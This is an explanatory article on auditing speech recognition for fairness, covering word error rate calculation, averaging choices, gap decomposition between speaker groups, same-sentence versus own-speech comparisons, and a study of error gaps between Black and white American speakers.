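# Measuring fairness in speech recognition: same-sentence comparisons and error gaps between speaker groups

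## How recognition errors are counted and compared

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. People use it for captions, voice assistants and medical dictation, but it makes more mistakes for some speakers than for others. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 400 studies. The harms it lists include wrong drug names in dictated clinical notes, and automatically scored job interviews in which commercial software transcribes second-language speakers less accurately.

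A fairness audit measures such differences. The auditor runs recordings from two or more speaker groups through a system and checks each output against a reference transcript, the text treated as correct, which is either the prompt a speaker read or a human transcription. Beforehand, the auditor decides whether to have everyone say the same sentences or to collect what members of each group actually say, in their own words and on their own topics.

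Published audits disagree. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) found some studies in which women get worse transcripts than men, some in which they get better ones, and others in which the answer depends on the subgroup. Most studies that compare several systems find them biased against the same groups, so Herron and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in method, some of which are simply differences in arithmetic.

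### Word error rate

Nearly every audit relies on the word error rate (WER), which Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, give as

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. Suppose a speaker says "she put the red bag on the chair" and the system returns "she put the bread bag on chair there".

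| Reference | she | put | the | red | bag | on | the | chair | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | she | put | the | bread | bag | on | – | chair | there |
| Error | | | | S | | | D | | I |

That makes three errors over eight reference words, a WER of 37.5%.

The scoring program finds this alignment by looking for the smallest number of edits that turns one word sequence into the other. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) points out that more than one set of edits can give the smallest total. In this example, pairing "red" with "bread", "the" with "chair" and "chair" with "there" gives three substitutions and no deletions or insertions. The WER stays at 37.5%, but the number of insertions depends partly on how the program breaks ties.

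WER can exceed 100% because it divides the number of errors by the number of words in the reference, and a system can insert any number of extra words. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* from Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser. The speaker read a ten-word sentence about an officer named Boyd, and Whisper output "the 1st day of" three times. None of those twelve words matches the reference, so the output counts as ten substitutions and two insertions, which gives a WER of 120%.

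An empty output has a word error rate of exactly 100%, because every reference word counts as deleted. It can therefore rank above a partly correct output whose error rate exceeds 100%. In *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes*, Moore and Li (2026) trained several systems on Kham Tibetan. Tibetan spelling does not show word boundaries, so they used a dictionary program to divide the text into words for scoring. One system returned nothing and scored 100%, while the small version of Whisper got a fair share of the characters right but scored 107.8%.

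Auditors handle extremely high error rates in different ways. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, cap each recording's error rate at 100% so that a few extreme outputs do not dominate the mean. Herron and colleagues found speakers whose average WER was above 100% and dropped anyone more than three standard deviations from the mean, reasoning that such scores probably reflect something peculiar to the individual. If the worst outputs cluster in one group, either method makes recognition look more accurate for that group than it is. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, the largest Whisper model inserted 9.62 words per hundred reference words on Indian-accented English and 0.96 on US-accented English, and many of the Indian-accent insertions came from repetition loops.

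Formatting differences also count as errors unless both texts are cleaned up first. A system that writes "93" where the reference has "ninety-three" gets an error for a word it recognised correctly. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (2026) gives a Dutch example in which the digits "2025", scored against the same year in words, produce a WER of 200%. Auditors therefore normalise both texts before scoring by lowercasing them, removing punctuation, expanding contractions and choosing one way to write numbers. The choice of convention usually makes little difference. When Alsayegh and Masood switched from digits to spelled-out numbers, no severity group's WER changed by more than 0.7 percentage points. Skipping normalisation adds more error, up to 2% WER according to *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026), which examines languages for which the commonly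 used Whisper code does only basic normalisation. The added errors cancel out between groups only if the groups use numbers and contractions about equally often.

### Averaging over words, utterances or speakers

A group's WER summarises many recordings, and there are at least three ways to produce it. Call each separately scored recording an utterance, with $e_i$ errors and $N_i$ reference words in utterance $i$. Moore and Li write the first two averages as

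$$E_{\text{words}} = \frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i N_i} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{utterances}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e_i}{N_i}$$

The left-hand formula pools all errors and all words, so every word has equal weight and long recordings dominate. The right-hand formula takes the mean of the WERs of the $n$ utterances, so a two-word reply weighs as much as a long sentence. The third method, which Herron and colleagues recommend, computes an average for each speaker, then takes the mean over speakers.

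Take an invented group of two people. Speaker A has contributed a lot of easy material, and speaker B a little hard material.

| Speaker | Utterances | Words in each | Errors in each | WER of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| B | 1 | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The group has 15 errors in 100 words, a WER of 15%. The mean WER is 18% over the ten utterances and 30% over the two speakers, halfway between A's 10% and B's 50%. These speaker rates are averages over each speaker's utterances. Pooling B's words instead gives B 7 errors in 20 words, or 35%, and lowers the speaker mean to 22.5%.

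Short utterances cause much of this spread. *Fast Word Error Rate Estimation Using Self-Supervised Representations for Speech and Text* (2023) attributes one speaker's high average to a large share of short recordings, and notes that the error rate of a one-word utterance is either 0 or at least 100%. A group that gives many one-word answers will therefore look worse under the utterance average than under the word average, even though both are computed from the same transcripts.

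Herron and colleagues calculate error rates by speaker first for two reasons: a person who talks more than the rest should not determine the whole group's result, and errors from the same speaker are not independent evidence. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) also makes the second point when it criticizes the common practice of computing a single WER for each subgroup. Sekkat and colleagues, who produced a fairness dataset for the audio company Sonos, defend the utterance average as simpler.

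The choice between averaging over utterances and averaging over speakers matters more when some people contribute many more utterances than others. Alsayegh and Masood tested commercial systems on speakers with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech. For the severe cases, GPT-4o's WER was 60.1% averaged over utterances and 60.7% averaged over speakers, and the two averages differed by at most about 1.6 points for any system. But three of the four severe speakers had supplied similar numbers of utterances, between 84 and 91 each, while the fourth had supplied 20. Contributions to crowdsourced collections can be far more uneven.

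The Open ASR Leaderboard, a running public comparison, ranks systems by their mean WER across datasets, so three hours of TED talks count as much as a hundred hours of financial meetings (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Open ASR Leaderboard*). In March 2026, the best English system had a mean WER of 5.42%, a figure that carries no information about who the speakers were.

### Absolute gap and WER ratio

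Two common ways to compare groups' WERs are the absolute gap, which is one group's WER minus the other's in percentage points, and the WER ratio, which is one divided by the other. Ginjala and colleagues ran nine systems on Fair-Speech, a collection of voice-assistant commands from 593 US speakers. One system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a WER of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers, which is an absolute gap of 5.66 points and a ratio of 3.03. The same ratio also appears in print as "203% higher". The absolute gap and the ratio can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

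Papers use different names for these measures, which makes them harder to compare. Herron and colleagues express each group's WER as a percentage above or below the average for the whole dataset, and use "WER gap" for the difference between the best and worst groups' percentages. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's overall WER on Fair-Speech was 4.73%, which puts Black speakers about 79% above the average and white speakers about 41% below it. The "WER gap" is therefore roughly 120, while the two groups' error rates differ by 5.66 percentage points.

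The absolute gap and the ratio both depend on how the error rates were averaged. If the invented pair of speakers above is compared with a second group whose error rate is 15% on every recording, the absolute gap is zero when averaging over words, 3 percentage points over utterances and 15 over speakers. The ratio ranges from 1 to 2.

### How a recogniser combines sound with expectation

The choice of sentences affects the error count because a recogniser uses more than sound to identify words. Many word sequences sound nearly alike, especially through a phone microphone, so the system selects one partly by how likely the words are to occur together.

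Older systems kept the two kinds of evidence apart. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, describe the classical design, in which an acoustic model scores how well the audio fits a candidate transcript, a language model scores how probable the transcript is as text, and a search procedure looks for the best combination. With $X$ for the audio and $W$ for a word sequence, the system picks the $W$ that maximises

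$$P(X \mid W)\, P(W)$$

The first factor is about sound and the second about wording. An engineer can also add a separate language model to a newer recogniser, with a weight $\alpha$ that sets its influence. In the version that Tabrej and colleagues give, each candidate $y$ gets the score

$$\log P_{\text{AM}}(y \mid X) + \alpha \log P_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

where AM stands for the acoustic model and LM for the language model. Say someone utters the words "grow sea monkeys", and the system is choosing between that and "go see monkeys". Give the correct phrase a sound score of −10 and a language score of −12, and its rival −11 and −8 (the numbers are made up). On sound alone the correct phrase wins. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 the totals are −16 and −15, and the wrong one wins, because its words are more ordinary.

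Most current systems convert speech to text with a single neural network, trained on recordings paired with transcripts. Even without a separate language model, such a network learns which wording to expect. *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) describes how the network picks up an internal language model that reflects the text it was trained on. Researchers can estimate this internal model by blanking out the audio signal inside the network and checking which words it still rates as likely.

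How strong these expectations are depends on the decoder, the part of the network that writes out the text. Ginjala and colleagues sort recognisers into three generations:

- Systems that use connectionist temporal classification (CTC) predict the characters for each slice of audio without looking at what they have already written, so they have no language model unless an engineer adds one.
- Encoder-decoder systems such as Whisper choose each piece of text in light of the pieces before it, and so learn a language model from their training transcripts.
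- The newest systems feed the audio into a large language model that has already learned from huge amounts of written text.

All three remain in use, though the third is the most accurate. In the March 2026 rankings that Srivastav and colleagues report, six of the ten English systems with the lowest average WER used a large language model as the decoder, and the best CTC system ranked 34th.

In one real recording, a speaker with an Indian accent read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and the largest Whisper model returned "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The output is a fluent English sentence, but it has six edits against seven reference words, a WER of 86%. Accent and unusual wording probably both contributed, but we can't separate their effects from one recording. A stronger language model doesn't necessarily widen the gap between groups. IBM's Granite-Speech-8B,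 which has a large language model as its decoder, had the lowest error ratio between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups in the same tests, leaving aside the much less accurate CTC system.

Two groups can therefore get different error rates because their speech sounds different, because they use different words, or both. A same-sentence comparison scores the groups on recordings of identical wording. In a different-recordings comparison, the wording varies from speaker to speaker, so part of the gap can come from the words themselves.

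## What each comparison estimates

A same-sentence comparison and a different-recordings comparison can give very different gaps for the same recogniser and the same two groups, even when both are done correctly. This is because they average the same underlying error rates over different sentences.

### Two averages

Write $r_g(s)$ for the expected WER when a member of group $g$ says sentence $s$, and $q_g(s)$ for the share of the group's speech that sentence $s$ makes up. The group's average error over its own sentences is

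$$E_g(q_g) = \sum_s q_g(s)\, r_g(s)$$

In a same-sentence comparison, one fixed set of shares $q^*(s)$, which the auditor chooses, takes the place of each group's own. The average becomes

$$E_g(q^*) = \sum_s q^*(s)\, r_g(s)$$

The gap on own speech is $E_B(q_B) - E_A(q_A)$, so both the error rates and the sentences change from one group to the other. The same-sentence gap is

$$E_B(q^*) - E_A(q^*) = \sum_s q^*(s)\,[\,r_B(s) - r_A(s)\,]$$

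and here only the error rates change.

The rate $r_g(s)$ depends on everything in the recording apart from the words, including the speaker's accent, voice and speed, the microphone, and the room. Comparing identical sentences therefore isolates the effect of speakers' voices only if the recording conditions match too. The rate also depends on whether people read the sentence aloud or came up with it themselves, because read and spontaneous speech sound different.

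The shares are also hard to estimate. An auditor who has interviews about people's childhoods can estimate $q_g$ for such interviews, but the estimate may be inaccurate for what the same people dictate to a phone. Some sentences also occur in only one group's speech. To measure $r_A(s)$ for a sentence that only members of B use, the auditor would have to ask members of A to read aloud a sentence they don't use themselves.

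### A worked example

Suppose sentences are either easy or hard, and all are the same length. The recogniser makes twice as many errors on group B as on group A for both kinds, and B's speech contains more hard sentences.

| Group | WER on easy sentences | WER on hard sentences | Easy share of own speech | WER on own speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 10% | 80% | 5.2% |
| B | 8% | 20% | 50% | 14.0% |

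The last column is the weighted average, which is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 for A and 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 20 = 14.0 for B. The groups' WERs on their own speech differ by 8.8 percentage points, or a ratio of about 2.7.

Now let both groups say the same sentences. The result depends on which sentences the auditor picks.

| Sentences that both groups say | A's WER | B's WER | Absolute gap | WER ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
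| Easy only | 4.0% | 8.0% | 4.0 | 2 |
| A's mix (80% easy) | 5.2% | 10.4% | 5.2 | 2 |
| B's mix (50% easy) | 7.0% | 14.0% | 7.0 | 2 |
| Hard only | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 | 2 |

If a fraction $h$ of the script is hard, the same-sentence gap is $4 + 6h$ points. The gap is 4 points for a script of only simple commands and 10 points for a script of only hard sentences, compared with 8.8 points in daily use. So holding the wording fixed can shrink or widen the gap.

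The ratio stays at 2 only because B's error rate is double A's on both kinds of sentence. If B's rate on hard sentences were 15% instead of 20%, the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5 as the script got harder.

### Splitting the gap into parts

The 8.8-point gap combines a difference in how the groups sound with a difference in what they say. We can separate the two by starting from group A's WER of 5.2% and changing one at a time. Giving A the error rates of B while keeping A's sentences raises the WER to 10.4%, so the pronunciation part is 5.2 points. Giving A the sentences of B while keeping A's error rates raises it to 7.0%, so the wording part is 1.8 points.

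Together they make 7.0 points, which leaves 1.8 unaccounted for. This remainder is an interaction: B says more of the hard sentences, and on hard sentences B's disadvantage is 10 points instead of 4. In symbols,

$$E_B(q_B) - E_A(q_A) = \underbrace{\sum_s q_A\,(r_B - r_A)}_{\text{pronunciation: } 5.2} + \underbrace{\sum_s (q_B - q_A)\, r_A}_{\text{wording: } 1.8} + \underbrace{\sum_s (q_B - q_A)(r_B - r_A)}_{\text{interaction: } 1.8}$$

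where every $q$ and $r$ refers to sentence $s$. On the ratio scale this example has no interaction. B's rates double the WER, B's wording multiplies it by 1.35, and 2 × 1.35 gives the full 2.7.

Social scientists call this method the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces its history. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a version in 1955 for questions such as how much of the difference in death rates between two populations comes from their age structures. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version for wage gaps that used regression, and neither knew of Kitagawa's work. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is the special case of the regression method in which the outcome is yes-or-no and the explanatory variables are categories. Her version needs only each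 group's rates and shares. An auditor can likewise split a WER gap using a published table, without access to the recordings.

Many analysts prefer two parts to three, so they add the interaction to one of the other two or split it evenly between them, as Kitagawa did.

| Where the interaction goes | Pronunciation part | Wording part | Pronunciation as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into wording (pronunciation measured on A's mix) | 5.2 | 3.6 | 59% |
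| Into pronunciation (measured on B's mix) | 7.0 | 1.8 | 80% |
| Half to each | 6.1 | 2.7 | 69% |

The data give no reason to prefer one row over another. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of row can change the sign of a part. They formed 139 subsets of intensive-care patient records and split the difference in death rates between men and women in each. With linear regression, 27 subsets had a part that was positive in one direction and negative in the other, although the reversal was statistically significant in only two. More flexible models produced more reversals. TabPFN, a pretrained neural network, produced them in 76 subsets, and 19 of these were significant at the 5% level.

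In the subset of patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition at admission accounted for 2.1 of those points. With men as the reference group, they accounted for −0.7 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

The same reversal can occur in speech recognition if sentences that are hard for one group are easy for the other. Suppose group A has a WER of 4% on ordinary commands and 10% on commands that contain local street names, while B has 12% and 8%, perhaps because the recogniser was trained on street names spoken by people who talk like B. If B uses more street names, in the same proportions as before, the difference in usage raises WER by 1.8 points at A's error rates and lowers it by 1.2 points at B's. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts always to report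 both directions. They also warn against averaging the two results, which hides the conflict when they have opposite signs.

*Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) explains that economists call the part of a gap due to group characteristics "explained" and the rest "unexplained". In a speech audit, wording is the explained part, but the label means only that a measured difference accounts for it, not that the difference is harmless. The unexplained part also includes the effects of whatever the analyst failed to measure. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, an analysis of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, notes this about its own results. If B's "hard" sentences are harder than A's, an auditor who sorts sentences only into easy and hard will attribute the extra errors to pronunciation. Comparing recordings of identical wording avoids that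 problem.

### How wording can hide a gap

In the example so far, B's wording makes the gap larger. If the four error rates stay the same but B says only easy sentences and A says an equal mix of both kinds, group B has a WER of 8% on its own speech and A has 7%. The gap shrinks from 8.8 points to 1, although the recogniser is exactly as bad at B's pronunciation as before.

On identical sentences, the groups still differ by 4 points with B's sentence mix and 7 points with A's. Splitting the 1-point gap on own speech as before gives 7 points for pronunciation, −3 for wording and −3 for the interaction. If two thirds of A's sentences were hard, the gap on own speech would be zero, and any higher share of hard sentences would make B look better served.

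The error gap in logs of real use can be small partly because the system has failed some users often enough to change how they speak to it. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites research in which African American users changed their speech in order to be recognised. Someone who has learned that a voice assistant only handles short, plain commands will keep to those.

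### Wording as confounder or mediator

Whether an audit should hold wording fixed depends on why the groups' wording differs. A confounder is a factor, such as microphone quality, that differs between groups in the data and affects errors without being part of the effect under study. A mediator is a factor through which group membership affects errors. Wording can be either. If researchers interviewed group A about hobbies and group B about medical history, the drug names in B's recordings are a confounder. If members of B grew up speaking a dialect whose grammar the recogniser handles badly, that grammar is a mediator.

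The decomposition doesn't help with this, since the arithmetic is the same in both cases. *Decomposing mental health inequities* points out that mediation methods require analysts to assume a causal order among the variables, which an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition does not.

One reason to have all speakers read the same sentences is that groups in a test set can differ because of how the data happened to be collected. Herron and colleagues imagine a test set in which 1 in 20 men but only 1 in 100 women have Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise. A careless auditor would conclude that the system is biased against men. A test set has the same flaw if one group happens to talk about topics that are harder to recognise, and using identical sentences removes that difference in topic.

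Fixed wording also helps trace the source of a gap, which *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* lists among the open problems of fairness measurement. A gap may come from how people sound, from their grammar and vocabulary, or from both. The paper proposes adding a numerical summary of each reference transcript to the statistical model. If group membership still predicts errors after that, the sound of the speech contributes substantially to the gap. Engineers who know this can collect more varied voices instead of more varied text.

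However, dialect grammar is part of the speech a recogniser is supposed to transcribe. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a variety of English, with its own regular pronunciation and grammar, that many Black Americans speak to varying degrees. Its speakers sometimes leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", which linguists call a null copula. If a recogniser transcribes this as "she is happy", it has inserted one word into a two-word reference transcript, which gives a word error rate (WER) of 50%.

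Mojarad and Tang measured the effect of a null copula (leaving out "is" or "are") in 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers, using five recognisers. They compared it with the shortening of final consonant clusters, a pronunciation feature that makes "test" sound like "tes". Utterances with a null copula had WERs 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher than utterances that included the "is" or "are". A shortened cluster made the word harder to recognise in every system, but it added at most 3.2 points to the WER of the utterance. When each utterance was counted only once, cluster shortening had no reliable effect on WER in four of the five systems.

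These numbers need some caution because the utterances with a copula may have differed in other ways from those without one. Among utterances that also contained a consonant cluster, the null copula added only 3.0 to 9.0 points. The recognisers were also small or fairly old, and the best of them, Whisper's smallest English version, got 28.5% of words wrong. But scale didn't obviously help, since in the two families where Mojarad and Tang could compare versions, the null copula added more errors in the stronger version.

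Same-sentence comparisons can also miss errors caused by dialect vocabulary. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) reports that a large version of Whisper correctly transcribed 75% of the words that differed from Standard German only in pronunciation or word form, but made errors on 63% of the words specific to a dialect. A test in which everyone read Standard German would contain none of those dialect-specific words.

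Pronunciation still matters a great deal, at least for Black Americans. A 2020 audit of five commercial systems, which Mojarad and Tang cite, found that the racial gap was just as large on identical phrases. The objection to fixed wording is that it leaves out errors caused by differences in grammar, which some speakers can avoid only by giving up their own grammar. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of research in several disciplines, counts "coerced linguistic assimilation" among the harms of speech recognition, alongside high error rates. A test that has speakers read a script in standard English requires that assimilation from the start.

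Adding dialect sentences to a fixed script doesn't let a same-sentence comparison capture errors that arise because groups word things differently. The comparison measures only the difference between groups on each sentence. Suppose a recogniser gets 30% of words wrong in null-copula sentences and 10% wrong in all others, whoever is speaking. The same-sentence gap is then zero for every possible script. But if group B uses the null copula in a fifth of its sentences and group A never does, the WER on each group's own speech is 14% for B and 10% for A.

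A stronger argument for same-sentence comparisons is that people's own speech mixes dialect with topic. A recogniser shouldn't look biased because an interviewer asked one group harder questions. Auditors can partly solve this by fixing the topic but not the words, for instance by having everyone describe the same picture. This removes the effect of the interviewer's choices while preserving differences in dialect grammar. Topics that people choose for themselves remain difficult. If one group asks for songs by artists whose names the system can't spell, the choice of topic looks more like a mediator, part of how group membership leads to errors, than an accident of sampling.

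Someone might also accept that dialect grammar is a mediator and still want to exclude it. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) define a resolving variable as one that group membership influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". Their example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. After adjustment for department, women had a slightly higher rate. Anyone who regards department choice as a resolving variable sees no discrimination in the overall difference.

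The parallel between dialects and departments is weak. A department with few places has to turn most applicants away, whereas a recogniser does not have to fail on "she happy". A vendor could argue that such constructions are hard to recognise, whoever uses them, because they are rare, but developers are partly responsible for that rarity. Mojarad and Tang cite research showing that AAVE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text, and that common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream American English.

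A variable can be resolving in one application and not in another. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) gives the example of physical strength, which an employer may reasonably consider when hiring for manual work but not for other jobs. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) likewise treats an indirect effect as justified or not depending on the mediator it passes through. When software checks whether a caller has read out a set passphrase, wording can't differ between groups, and only pronunciation matters. In court transcripts or medical dictation, a speaker's grammar does not seem to excuse an error.

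Leaving this decision to the vendor would be unwise. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that decision makers can manipulate a test by choosing which attributes count as legitimate, and recommends leaving the choice to domain experts or law officers. In the worked example, a vendor who could declare wording legitimate and also write the script could reduce the gap from 8.8 points to 4.0 without changing the recogniser.

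More data on errors wouldn't settle this either. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no test based only on the joint distribution of group, features and outcome can determine in general whether a prediction contains discrimination that no resolving variable justifies, because different causal processes can produce the same distribution. The table of error rates for groups A and B would look the same whether B's dialect contained harder constructions or an interviewer had given B harder topics, so an auditor has to find out how the recordings were produced.

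Herron and colleagues conclude that the right control depends on the question. They argue that if groups use different vocabulary and grammar in real life, a test set in which everyone says comparable things cannot faithfully estimate the bias people encounter. Controlling the text helps, in their view, when the aim is to measure only the bias due to the acoustic features of the voice. They want researchers to make this choice deliberately for each study. Their advice leaves open which number should represent a system's fairness when only one can be reported. For a product that transcribes what people choose to say, the error gap on speech in speakers' own words is the better choice, provided the recordings resemble actual use.

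### The link to general fairness criteria

Research on algorithmic fairness has formal criteria that correspond roughly to these comparisons. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, state two of them for algorithms that help decide which defendants to detain before trial. Statistical parity, which other authors call demographic parity, requires equal detention rates in every racial group. Conditional statistical parity requires equal rates only among defendants who are alike on a set of "legitimate" factors, such as the number of prior convictions. Let $D = 1$ stand for detention, $G$ for the defendant's group and $L$ for the legitimate factors. For every group $g$ and every value $l$ of those factors, the two conditions are

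$$P(D = 1 \mid G = g) = P(D = 1) \qquad\qquad P(D = 1 \mid L = l,\, G = g) = P(D = 1 \mid L = l)$$

If the error rate replaces the detention decision, statistical parity becomes $E_A(q_A) = E_B(q_B)$, which means the gap is zero when each group is measured on its own speech. If the legitimate factor is the sentence, conditional statistical parity becomes $r_A(s) = r_B(s)$ for every sentence $s$. This is stricter than a zero gap on one script, because a group's higher error rates on some sentences in the script can be offset by lower rates on others.

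Herron and colleagues make this connection for speech recognition, but the match is only approximate. Statistical parity concerns a system's decisions, whether or not they are right, while WER compares the output with a correct answer. In that respect, comparing WER between groups is closer to criteria that require equal error rates. Lin and colleagues note that the standard versions of both kinds of criterion apply to yes-or-no decisions and need adapting for transcripts, for instance by recording whether each WER exceeds some threshold.

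The worked example suggests that conditional statistical parity is a different requirement from statistical parity, although Herron and colleagues also describe it as the more rigorous of the two. Suppose engineers fixed the pronunciation problem completely, so that both groups had a WER of 4% on easy sentences and 10% on hard ones. Conditional parity would hold but statistical parity would not, because with the original mixes of sentences B would still have a WER of 7.0% on its own speech, against A's 5.2%. Statistical parity can also hold without conditional parity. If, before the repair, B said only easy sentences and two thirds of A's sentences were hard, the two groups would have the same overall WER even though B's error rate on every sentence was twice A's. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that conditional parity, unlike the other definitions they discuss, does not necessarily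 reduce racial disparities.

A third criterion, counterfactual fairness, concerns individuals. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. With $G$ for the group, $X$ for the person's other observed attributes, $U$ for background factors that nothing else in the causal model influences and $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, they require

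$$P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow g}(U) = y \mid X = x, G = g) = P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow g'}(U) = y \mid X = x, G = g)$$

for every output $y$ and every other group $g'$. The subscript $G \leftarrow g'$ means that group membership takes the value $g'$ and everything it causes changes accordingly.

If growing up in another group would have given someone a different grammar, the imagined counterpart uses that grammar, and the correct transcript changes too. An auditor would then have to check whether the error rate stays the same, because the output should change. On this reading, counterfactual fairness covers both pronunciation and dialect wording, and leaves out only differences that group membership did not cause, such as an interviewer's choice of topic. It is therefore closer to the own-speech comparison than to the same-sentence one.

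Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness differs from statistical parity in general (*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, 2022; *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, 2024).

In speech research, "counterfactual fairness" usually has a narrower meaning. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022) describes a training method that keeps the text fixed, alters the speaker's voice, and penalises the recogniser when its results on the two versions differ. Because the text is fixed, a speaker's group can affect the comparison only through sound, not through wording. Kusner and colleagues allow for such path-specific variants, but choosing this one means deciding beforehand that wording doesn't count. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that the criterion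 has no definite meaning until someone chooses which counterfactual worlds to consider.

Even the narrow version is hard to test because, as Lin and colleagues explain, no current method can change a speaker's group and nothing else in a recording. Auditors who try it use voice conversion, software that makes one person's recording sound like another's. The software also changes other features of the voice and leaves detectable artefacts in the audio. If the recogniser makes more errors on the converted voice, the artefacts may be the reason.

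## One study that made both comparisons: Black and white speakers on five commercial systems

In spring 2019, researchers at Stanford and Georgetown ran interviews with Black and white Americans through commercial recognisers made by Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) first compared the groups on whatever each speaker had said, and then on a small set of phrases that speakers in both groups happened to use. The companies have had seven years to replace those systems, so the error rates are out of date. The study is still useful because both comparisons use the same interviews and recognisers.

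### The interviews and the matching

The Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of interviews that linguists recorded to study how people talk. Koenecke and colleagues used its interviews from Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural and almost entirely Black community in North Carolina. These speakers used AAVE to varying degrees. The white speakers came from a similar collection, Voices of California, and lived in Sacramento or in rural Humboldt County.

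The team cut snippets of 5 to 50 seconds from each interview, choosing stretches in which only the interviewee spoke. They then used propensity-score matching, which meant estimating how likely each snippet was to come from a Black speaker, given the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length, and pairing snippets from the two groups that had nearly the same estimate. This left 2,141 snippets from 73 Black speakers and 2,141 from 42 white speakers, a total of 19.8 hours of audio with an average snippet length of 17 seconds. The two sets were alike in age, gender and snippet length, but not in wording, region or recording equipment.

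Before scoring, the team changed "aks" to "ask" in the reference transcripts, because no recogniser outputs "aks". They also removed filler words and swear words, which the five systems treat differently.

### Error rates on each group's own words

| | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| WER, average of five systems | 35% | 19% |
| WER, Microsoft (most accurate) | 27% | 15% |
| WER, Apple (least accurate) | 45% | 23% |
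| WER for men, average of five systems | 41% | 21% |
| WER for women, average of five systems | 30% | 17% |
| Snippets with an average WER above 50% | 23% | 1.6% |

The average WERs differ by 16 percentage points, a ratio of 1.84. The ratio in the last row is much larger, about 14, because almost none of the white speakers' snippets had more than half their words wrong. Koenecke and colleagues treat such transcripts as unusable. Their share is a better indicator than the mean of how often someone would have to give up on the software, though the 50% line is a convention.

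Error rates also varied among the Black speakers. The median snippet had a WER of 20% in Rochester, close to the medians at the two Californian sites, and 38% in Princeville. To find out why, a linguist listened to 150 of the snippets, 50 from each CORAAL site, and counted the AAVE features in each one. A snippet's dialect density is this count divided by its number of words.

One Princeville speaker said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name". The linguist found three features of pronunciation: a dropped final consonant in "at", a "d" sound at the start of "that", and a weakened "r" in "Enterprise". The linguist also found two features of grammar: the "done" that marks a completed action and the missing plural ending on "name". Five features in 13 words give a density of 0.38.

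| Site | Speakers | Median WER | Average dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 13 | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 | 18% | not measured |
| Humboldt County | 25 | 15% | not measured |

Snippets with a higher density had higher error rates (correlation 0.74). Men had a higher average density than women (0.13 against 0.096), in line with their higher error rate. In *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024) ran the same 150 snippets through four recognisers built on networks first trained on untranscribed audio, and found lower but still clear correlations, between 0.44 and 0.61.

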